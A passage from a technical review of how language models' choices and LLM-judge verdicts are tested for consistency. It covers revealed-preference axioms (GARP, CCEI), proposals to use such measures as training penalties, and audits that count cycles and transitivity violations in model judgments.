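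This condition can fail even when GARP holds. Suppose a dollar paid if it rains costs 1 and a dollar paid if it stays dry costs 2. An investor with 10 to spend buys $2 for rain and $4 for dry weather. When the prices are reversed and the investor has 30 to spend, the investor buys $12 for rain and $6 for dry weather. The second portfolio would have cost 24 at the first prices, more than the 10 available, so there is no cycle. But in the first case the investor bought more dry-weather dollars at twice the price, which makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. The second choice makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather.

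Echenique and Saito's axiom generalizes this reasoning. The tester pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones and divides the price of each larger payoff by the price of the smaller. Each state and each portfolio must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. The investor's beliefs and the differences in income then cancel out, and the price ratios of an expected-utility maximizer cannot multiply to more than 1. In the example, they multiply to 2 × 2 = 4.

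Andrews calculates the penalty by ignoring comparisons between payoffs that are close together and finding how large a gap the test must require before the violation disappears. In the example, each smaller payoff is half the larger one, and the penalty is 0.5. Unlike 1 − CCEI, this penalty is zero exactly when the axiom holds, even if there are ties. Andrews knows of no study that has applied the axiom to a language model's choices.

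Expected utility may also be too strict a standard. It rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people would want in a cautious AI adviser. It also rules out valuing money more in some states of the world than in others. Andrews points to theorems for weaker standards, and economists have begun testing them on human choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), for example, extends the CCEI by measuring how far budgets must shrink before the choices fit each of several stricter or looser theories.

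### Budget experiments with language models

Economists had tested language models for GARP violations before Andrews proposed using such tests as penalties. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo sets of 25 budgets, each with 100 points to divide between two goods. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model completed each task 100 times. Its average CCEI was at least 0.997 in every task, higher than that of people given the same problems, and between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets in each task contained no violation.

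These scores depended heavily on how the choices were presented. In one variation, Chen and colleagues gave prices as points per unit of a good instead of units per point, without changing any budget. In another, the model chose from eleven bundles instead of naming its own.

| Task | Original CCEI | Prices reworded | Eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
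| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the original wording, the model reliably bought less of a good when its relative price rose. When the prices were reworded, this relationship nearly vanished in two tasks and reversed in the sharing task. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the sensitivity to wording has persisted. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) reported results for several models on six diagnostics, including transitivity, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It found that the models were coherent about economic content but still responded to features with no economic relevance.

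Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the method to ethics instead of shopping. Seror tested 39 models on five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 combinations of answers, limited by a linear constraint that worked like a budget. A model's ideal combination might not be among the 100, so even a coherent model could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options.

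Seven of the 39 models scored better than 95% of these random choosers. If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have scored this well, so the result is evidence of some structure in the models' answers. But Seror could not distinguish most of the models from random choosers at this level, and did not treat even the seven as satisfying GARP exactly.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini different professional roles. Wen counted 99 violations with no specialist role, 88 with a biotechnology expert's role and 100 with an economist's. Only the average CCEI changed sharply, falling from 0.916 with no role to 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist. These figures don't clearly support Andrews, who cites the work as showing that personas substantially reduce compliance with GARP. Wen also lists a CCEI of 0.873 for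 the GPT-3.5 data of Chen and colleagues, who report at least 0.997 in every original task. Chen and colleagues found no effect from roles that specified age, sex, education or ethnicity.

### How hard the tests are to pass

A high score means little if almost any set of choices would earn it. With the two budgets from the earlier example, a shopper who divides spending at random violates GARP only one time in nine. Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on their 25 budgets and found that 99.9% violated GARP, so GPT-3.5's original scores were far better than chance.

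Andrews suggests that GARP may have "more bite in richer settings", since language models can answer many more questions than people can. Asking about more budgets does make the test harder to pass, but adding more goods tends to make it easier. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A cycle requires the chooser to concentrate spending on goods that are cheap at the prices of another purchase. With many goods, nearly all ways of dividing a budget spread the money too evenly for this to happen.

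The effect is large even with a moderate number of goods. In simulations with prices as variable as those in American grocery data, Crawford and Tian found that over 90% of random choices passed with 10 budgets and 9 goods, and about 95% passed with 50 budgets and 20 goods. A tester can recover some power by using prices that vary less, or by testing a stricter theory. For example, with 24 goods and 10 budgets, almost any choices pass the basic test. If the theory also requires consistent preferences within each of six groups of four goods, at most 7% of random choices pass.

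Choosing each budget in response to the model's previous answer can weaken the test. Crawford and Tian simulated a well-known design in which each new budget is just large enough to buy the previous bundle. With 10 goods, 97% of random choices passed, compared with 77% with independently drawn budgets. This design also creates the exact ties that allow a CCEI of 1 when GARP fails.

Tests also need power against non-random choices, because a language model's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Andrews recommends describing the same problem in several ways, so that a model is penalized if its choices depend on the wording. A tester should draw new prices for each wording and pool the choices. If the budget stays exactly the same and the model picks two different bundles that both use it up, those two choices alone do not violate GARP, because the model could be indifferent between the bundles.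 Pooling cannot raise the CCEI, since any cycle in one set of choices is still there in the larger one.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Economists often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the chooser could have reached more cheaply, and that goal cannot be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. The number also doesn't match what the chooser could have saved by buying the same bundles more cheaply. In one of his examples the CCEI is 0.8, but swapping the two purchases between the two sets of prices would have saved 35%. The CCEI shrinks the budgets only until the weakest comparison in each cycle breaks, so it ignores how strong the other comparisons are.

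Another of Echenique's examples matters more for training. Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice is clearly more consistent, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. A training step that made a model like Bob behave like Alice would therefore leave Andrews's penalty unchanged at 0.2. Counting how many choices must be removed for the rest to satisfy GARP would distinguish them, since Alice would need to drop one choice in ten and Bob five. But this count changes only in whole numbers, which makes it awkward as a training penalty.

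Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the index has a precise meaning. If a chooser's CCEI is 0.9, there is a utility function under which they never overspend by materially more than 10% for the utility they get from a purchase. Under every well-behaved utility function, they overspend by about 10% or more at least once. This answers the charge that the number is meaningless, but the index is still not a good measure of how often someone is inconsistent, because it describes only the worst case. Andrews accepts that the limits on interpreting the index are "inherent to the measure".

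Psychologists have also questioned whether repeated measurements of the index agree. Nitsch et al. (2022) found low reliability for common measures of rationality in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. They attribute this mainly to how little people's scores differ, which means small fluctuations can reorder them. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports a more extreme case, a correlation of −0.03 between people's CCEI in two parts of one experiment, which the small spread of scores did not explain. The paper notes that the index is vulnerable to outliers because a single severe violation determines it.

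These results are a reason not to rank language models whose scores are all close to 1. They cast less doubt on large differences between conditions, such as GPT-3.5's fall from 0.997 to 0.698 when Chen and colleagues reworded the prices in the sharing task.

### Using the penalties in training

To use one of these measures in training, a developer would add it to the existing objective with some weight, for example task loss + λ(1 − CCEI). Responding to an earlier version of Andrews's paper, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) objected in *GARP-EFM* that the penalty might affect optimization algorithms in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose λ, and that the CCEI may be too unreliable to serve as a target. They instead fine-tuned a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP.

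Andrews's design deals with part of the optimization problem because, at fixed prices, its penalties change continuously with the model's answers, at least when the model buys some of every good. Andrews therefore prefers the CCEI to money-pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could extract from the chooser but can jump after a tiny change in a purchase. However, gradient descent works best when a penalty is also smooth, and the CCEI has kinks where the cycle that determines its value changes. A language model also writes its purchases as text, so a small change to its weights might leave them unchanged or replace one number with a very different one. Andrews does not propose a value for λ or report any training experiments.

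A model can also reduce the penalty to zero without being helpful. For example, always spending half the budget on each good satisfies GARP, whoever the shopper is and whatever they need. Andrews lists this kind of problem first among the proposal's limits, noting that a model that passes every test has some beliefs and some utility function, but both "could be terrible". The penalties are therefore meant to supplement human feedback and tests against known outcomes. Other limits are that the developer must decide which axioms are worth enforcing, and that the test of expected utility covers only money.

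### Applying the tests to a reward model

Andrews's review of existing evidence includes tests of language models and of Aguiar and Kashaev's forecasting model, but none of a reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, as of March 2026, no known study had run GARP tests on language models trained with methods that relax the Bradley–Terry assumption. Neither work offers evidence on whether these penalties would find errors in a reward model.

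A reward model only scores responses, so a tester would first have to turn its rewards into purchasing choices. For each budget, the tester could write a prompt in which the same shopper states an income and a list of prices and asks what to buy. The tester would then write about a hundred responses that differ only in the quantities they recommend, and treat the one with the highest reward as the model's choice.

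This test could expose inconsistencies in a scalar reward model, even though a search for cycles finds none. Each budget is a different prompt, and a scalar model's design does not force its choices across prompts to fit a single utility function.

A reward model that scores consistently could still violate GARP, because GARP assumes that more is always better. Suppose a reward model favours whichever bundle is closest to one unit of each good, and the tester offers only bundles that spend the whole budget. With the two budgets from the earlier example, the model would choose (2.4, 3.8) and (3.8, 2.4). These choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.86, although the same scoring rule produced both. Seror faced this difficulty with moral questions, where the best answer need not be the highest number on the scale, and used a version of the method that allows negative prices.

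De Finetti's test suits pairwise preference models better. If a model's output is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers one response to another, and each labeller has a strict ranking, then the possible combinations of events are the rankings. No Dutch book exists exactly when some mixture of rankings fits all the probabilities. For three responses, this condition is the triangle inequality. A model that gives P(A over B) = 0.9, P(B over C) = 0.9 and P(A over C) = 0.6 would violate it, with a penalty of 0.07. The Bradley–Terry formula always passes, so this test can't find errors in a standard scalar model. The linear program also grows quickly, from 120 rankings of five responses to 3.6 million rankings of ten.

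The budget tests apply to fewer tasks than the search for cycles. Afriat's theorem does not cover poems and essays, because they have no prices and cannot be bought in fractional amounts. A developer could use the theorem to test a reward model on shopping or investment advice, but a model that passed might still judge poems inconsistently.

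## Audits that count cycles in language-model judges

Since 2025, several research groups have looked for cycles in the verdicts of language-model judges. The rates they report range from zero to over half, largely because they counted different things.

### Counting cyclic triples

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency depends on the number of cyclic triples, which they called circular triads. A tester can find that number without inspecting every triple. Suppose a judge compares every pair among n responses without ties, and response i wins s_i of its comparisons. In the form that Pokharel and colleagues give, the number of cyclic triples is

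T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term is the total number of triples. A triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two. Response i does so in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting the sum of these counts leaves the number of cyclic triples. For example, five responses form 10 triples. If they win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, the second term is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, and two triples are cyclic.

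Dividing T by the number of triples gives the share of cyclic triples, which is 20% here. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of T to its largest possible value, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five responses the maximum is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. For a given share of cyclic triples, the coefficient depends on the number of responses. A judge with cycles in 5% of triples has a coefficient of 0.95 with three responses, 0.90 with five and 0.82 with thirty.

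Both measures treat a near miss like a flat contradiction. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, they record a cycle whether it gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance at all. Xu and colleagues therefore added a soft measure, which compares each observed win rate with the rate that the other two pairs imply under the Bradley–Terry model. Writing s_AC for the log-odds of A over C, and s_BC for those of B over C:

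predicted P(A over B) = σ(s_AC − s_BC)

They predict the other two pairs in the same way and average the three gaps between prediction and observation. They measure each gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match.

The soft measure tests for more than transitivity, so a confident judge can score badly even when its verdicts contain no cycles. Suppose a judge ranks the responses A, B, C and assigns 99% probability to each pairwise verdict. Because it gives A and B the same chance of beating C, the formula predicts a 50% chance that A beats B, while the judge gives 99%.

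### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo

Xu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks systems by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of one fixed baseline system. They took responses from 20 systems and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge them at temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable output. Each judge saw every pair of responses twice in each order. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

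The main test used four triples of systems with different gaps in performance. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which each judge violated transitivity, with and without this tie rule.

| Systems | GPT-4-Turbo, ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Best one far ahead | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
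| Worst one far behind | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

The headline rates were computed with ties allowed, and most of the violations they include are not cycles. When ties are possible, three comparisons have 27 possible results. Thirteen of these fit a ranking with ties and 14 do not, but only two of the 14 are cycles. A typical non-cycle violation is a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a win for A over C. Without the tie rule, neither judge had cycles on more than 3% of instructions. Comparing GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21–23% with the 25% expected from coin flips is therefore misleading, because the 25% covers only cycles.

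GPT-4-Turbo had more violations when systems were closely matched, by either measure, and Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all 6,840 ordered triples of the 20 systems. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern, and they suggest that it could barely tell the responses apart. Averaging its judgments over the two response orders cancelled much of its position bias and left many ties. Any remaining preference may have come from fixed biases, such as one towards long answers, which produce consistent rankings. That may be why the weaker judge had fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo on two of the four triples.

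Both judges date from 2023, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The experiments on what causes violations have aged better.

### Position bias and prompting

Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if the judge preferred the same response in both orders for all three pairs. With the three closest systems, GPT-4-Turbo was consistent on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of its 68 violations occurred on a consistent instruction. For these three systems, that instruction is therefore the only evidence that something besides position bias causes violations.

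The split also cannot show how many violations position bias caused, because judges are most sensitive to order on close pairs, where other errors are common too. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for readability. When the order of the two texts was swapped, it kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs.

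Changing how pairs are presented to the judge gives more direct evidence. Averaging the verdicts from both orders of each pair, rather than using one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the closest systems. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because position bias affected that judge on over 96% of instructions and averaging turned many of its verdicts into ties.

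Xu and colleagues also tried six prompts on the closest triple, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In some prompts, they asked the judge to reason before deciding, gave it a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the response, or let it declare a tie.

| Prompt | Consistent instructions | Violations, tie rule | Violations, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
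| Reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but doubled its violations, so reducing position bias does not guarantee fewer cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws out the judge's own criteria, which may change from pair to pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this idea. When judges wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair, the rate of incompatible verdicts between the two orders fell by 16%.

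Later evidence on whether reasoning makes judges more consistent is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort. But in *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that an 8B model DeepSeek had trained to reason violated transitivity in 45% of sets of four responses, against 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

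### Rankings that change with the baseline

AlpacaEval compares every system with the same baseline, which is safe only if the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 systems as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the systems kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave 61% of the systems the same place.

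This happened even though the overall win rates contained no cycle. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70%, and A beats C 60%. The majorities give the ranking A, B, C. But with C as the baseline, B scores 70% and A only 60%, so B ranks first. The cause is a failure of strong stochastic transitivity, which a search for cycles cannot detect.

Xu and colleagues did find a cycle in the win rates when they used one call per pair in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. They recommend comparing every system with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After a correction for length bias, this raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard of human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. Another version of the method matches each new system with opponents of similar strength, which reduces the number of opponents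 from 19 to about five in a field of 20.

### Newer judges

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, audited three judges on questions that call for long, explanatory answers. They asked for each verdict three times at temperature 0 and took the majority. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Despite these large differences in consistency, all three judges agreed with human choices 68–69% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for Llama and Gemini and hardly changed it for GPT-4o.

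These rates may overstate how common cycles are. Jahan and colleagues class a triple as "not testable" when the judge prefers B to both A and C, because no verdict on A and C could then complete a cycle. If labels are arbitrary, B ranks in the middle of only a third of consistent triples, so leaving out the untestable triples removes two-thirds of the consistent triples but none of the cycles. If Jahan and colleagues calculated their rates this way, cycles made up about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

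Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and one model wrote all six in the hard version. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two verdicts were incompatible on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat's were incompatible on 14% and 44%.

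To measure transitivity, Feng and colleagues counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, possibly with ties. On the hard questions, this count averaged 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Almost all of these changes come from sensitivity to the order of the answers. Each judge gave two verdicts on each of 15 pairs, and at least one must change whenever the two are incompatible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were incompatible on a quarter of the pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes and leaves 0.33 for cycles and conflicts over ties. For GPT-5-Chat, the remainder is about 0.16.

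None of these audits covers a pairwise preference model that outputs a probability directly. The closest evidence comes from six judges fine-tuned to evaluate responses. On the hard questions, five of the six gave incompatible verdicts less often than the models they started from. Skywork-Critic, for example, gave them on 44% of pairs, compared with 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose rate rose from 69% to 76%.

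*Pair Difficulty Matters* (September 2026) is a more recent audit, but its six judges are all small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. The share of cyclic triples was 0.0% for every judge on both tasks, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples had two ties and a win.

The paper argues that this second pattern can be reasonable. A scale that cannot detect differences of less than a gram will treat 10 and 10.6 grams as equal, and 10.6 and 11.2 as equal, but will tell 10 from 11.2. Similarly, a judge may be unable to separate the first of three essays from the second, or the second from the third, and still be right that the first is better than the third.

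### Why rates from different audits are not comparable

GPT-4o has a violation rate of 4.7% in one audit and 24.3% in another. The table shows how much the rate depends on what the auditors counted.

| Audit | Judge | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triples with any violation, including ties | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The same, without the tie rule | 0.25–2.9% |
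| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Triples with a cycle, perhaps only among testable ones | 4.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sets of four with any violation, including ties | 11.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sets of five with any violation, including ties | 24.3% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | GPT-4o-mini | Triples with a cycle | 1.4% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | GPT-4o-mini | Documents with at least one cycle among eight summaries | 46.7% |
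| *Pair Difficulty Matters* | GPT-5.4-mini | Triples with a cycle | 0.0% |
| *Pair Difficulty Matters* | GPT-5.4-mini | Triples with a violation involving ties | 9.9–13.8% |

Larger sets of candidates are more likely to contain a violation because they contain more triples. A set of four responses has four triples, and a set of five has ten. If GPT-4o violated transitivity in 3% of triples, independently of one another, 11% of sets of four and 26% of sets of five would contain a violation, close to what Wang and colleagues found. Eight summaries form 56 triples, which is how GPT-4o-mini could have cycles in only 1.4% of triples but on nearly half of the documents.

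Ties can hide cycles as well as add other violations. *Pair Difficulty Matters*, like the audit by Wang and colleagues, counts a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict changes with the order. Under this rule, a judge guessing at random would tie on half of all pairs and have cycles in only 3% of triples. The absence of cycles in GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. When Wang and colleagues added up GPT-4o's probabilities from the two orders instead of recording disagreements as ties, its violation rate for sets of four fell from 11.7% to 2.8%.

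How close the responses are in quality depends on the criterion as well as on which systems wrote them. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Llama 3.1 70B's preferences contained at least one cycle on 33% of documents when it judged the coherence of summaries and on 67% when it judged their fluency. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judge had few differences to rank them by.

Auditors also differ in how they handle presentation order, which affects how many cycles position bias creates. Pokharel and colleagues chose one order at random for each pair, while Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, averaged the probabilities from both orders before counting. Wasson and colleagues kept the two orders separate when they asked models, including GPT-5.2, to choose between moral principles. The two orders and six levels of severity gave 12 sets of choices, and no model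 met any one of the study's transitivity conditions in all 12.

Sampling temperature determines how much a judge's uncertainty affects its verdicts. Suppose a judge gives A a 60% chance against B, B a 60% chance against C, and A a 60% chance against C. At temperature 0, it always picks the likelier response and never produces a cycle. If it samples its verdicts with these probabilities instead, a cycle appears 24% of the time. Suppose a second judge is the same except that it gives A only a 40% chance against C. It produces a cycle every time at temperature 0, but only 28% of the time when sampling. With one sampled verdict per pair, an auditor would struggle to tell the two judges apart.

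## Statistical tests of whether cycles are random noise

If a judge's verdicts vary between samples, a tester can ask each question many times and take the majority verdict. This works when the judge has one ranking and applies it unreliably. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C and the judge follows it 60% of the time on every pair. A cycle appears 24% of the time with one verdict per pair, but only about 2% of the time with majorities over 101 verdicts per pair.

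Repeating comparisons does not help if the judge switches between rankings. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine an academic who offers to meet a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. From nearest to farthest, the three possible places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the year she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Her preferences are transitive every day, but her majority choices form a cycle, just as they would if the three rankings belonged to three voters. If the student offers each pair once, on random days, the choices form a cycle a third of the time. If he offers each pair 101 times, the majority choices form a cycle almost every time.

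Suppose a person chooses A over B 2/3 of the time, B over C 2/3 of the time, and A over C 1/3 of the time. A test of weak stochastic transitivity would classify her as irrational because her majority choices form a cycle, but she satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the largest value it allows. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a man who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form no cycle, but they break the triangle inequality (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1), so no mixture of rankings can explain them.

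A tester cannot tell from the number of cycles which explanation is right. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a chooser who prefers the higher of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, even though reversing a single preference would give a perfect ranking in either case.

### Testing for a single score

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one score per item, plus random noise, could explain the choices of seven open-weight language models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars. Each task had 50 items. Every model saw each pair in both orders and under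 four wordings, with random letters as labels, and answered several times in each condition.

A single score with independent noise implies strong stochastic transitivity, so Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of it. They ordered the items by their average win rate, labelled each triple A, B, C in that order, and averaged this quantity over all triples:

max(max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C), 0)

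If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, the triple contributes 0.2.

This average, called the deficit, will be above zero even for a perfectly consistent model, because win rates estimated from a limited number of samples are inexact. Chawla and colleagues therefore estimated how large a deficit chance could produce. They fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates, and never falls as that gap grows. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of comparisons as the real one, and counted how many had a deficit at least as large as the real dataset's.

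The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated deficits for nearly every model and task. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Differences between prompts did not account for the result. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess over chance remained significant at the 5% level in all eight for each of the 27 combinations of model and task they report. The size of the excess varied widely, with a median of 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The smaller figure is statistically significant but has no practical importance. For five of the six models with results on all four tasks, the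 excess was largest on the Moral Machine.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent noise can explain these choices. However, a single ranking could explain them if the error rate differs between pairs. In the 80%, 70%, 60% example, the majority choice in every pair matches the ranking A, B, C. The judge may find A and C harder to compare because they have less in common. The simulations also use average win rates in place of the underlying scores, an approximation that Chawla and colleagues justify only when the scores are close together.

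The test adapts work by Singh and Davidov (2024), *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, which shows that strong transitivity can fail well before the majorities form a cycle. Like combinatorial Hodge theory, the paper splits preferences into a single-score part and a cyclic part. In its three-item example, strong transitivity fails once the cyclic part is more than half as strong as the single-score part, but the majorities form a cycle only once it is more than twice as strong.

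Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests, which compare observed results with fitted scores, cannot detect lack of fit if the comparisons contain no loops. Ordinary reward-model data contains no loops because each response typically appears in only one comparison.

### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues suspected that the models were drawing on several rankings, as the academic does. To test this, they extended the Bradley–Terry model to a mixture:

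P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_A,k − r_B,k)]

The language model uses component k with probability π_k, and each component has its own set of rewards, r_A,k, r_B,k and so on. Within a component, the model flips a coin with probability α_k and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The coin flips account for cases where a model states that it is choosing at random, as some did on moral dilemmas.

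The fit allows up to five components and favours using few. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), which is 3 for three equally common components and close to 1 when one component dominates. An asterisk marks the four fits where the fitting algorithm did not settle on a reliable answer.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
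|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human figure comes from votes in the original Moral Machine experiment. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, corresponds to protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, corresponds to protecting doctors, executives and people crossing legally, and a third has the remaining 15%. Because the votes come from many people, these components may reflect differences between people rather than individuals changing their minds. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the largest human one (rank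 correlation 0.68).

On factual questions, extra components are mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its largest component. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Asking the model again would not correct this, because its answers would still come from the same wrong rankings.

To check whether the mixture was just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the models' choices on them. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices as well as or better than a single set of rewards. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and populations.

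The mixture's better predictions are good evidence against a single set of rewards, but weaker evidence that there are several rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could produce the same result. They also did not compare the mixture with other models that allow cycles, such as those that represent each item by several numbers.

Not all the component counts fit the theory. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted count was one, although the earlier test had rejected a single score in all eight. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, with an excess deficit of 0.077 and a count of 1.00. Either the fit missed some rankings or something else caused the violations. Two other combinations had counts of 4.89 and 4.86, close to the maximum of five. On simulated data, the method recovered up to three components well but was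 less accurate with five.

### Testing for any mixture of rankings

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse and told them to answer "1" or "2". They removed sampling noise by reading the probability that the model assigned to each answer. The same prompt always gives the same probabilities, so one query per prompt is enough. The models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off.

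Each act was a one-sentence vignette in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. There were six groups of seven vignettes, from the most to the least severe. Every pair within a group appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. Wasson and colleagues tested each set in three ways:

- A weak ordering exists if one ranking agrees with the model's choices at least 50% of the time on every pair.
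- A decisive ordering exists if one ranking agrees at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- A mixture exists if some combination of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

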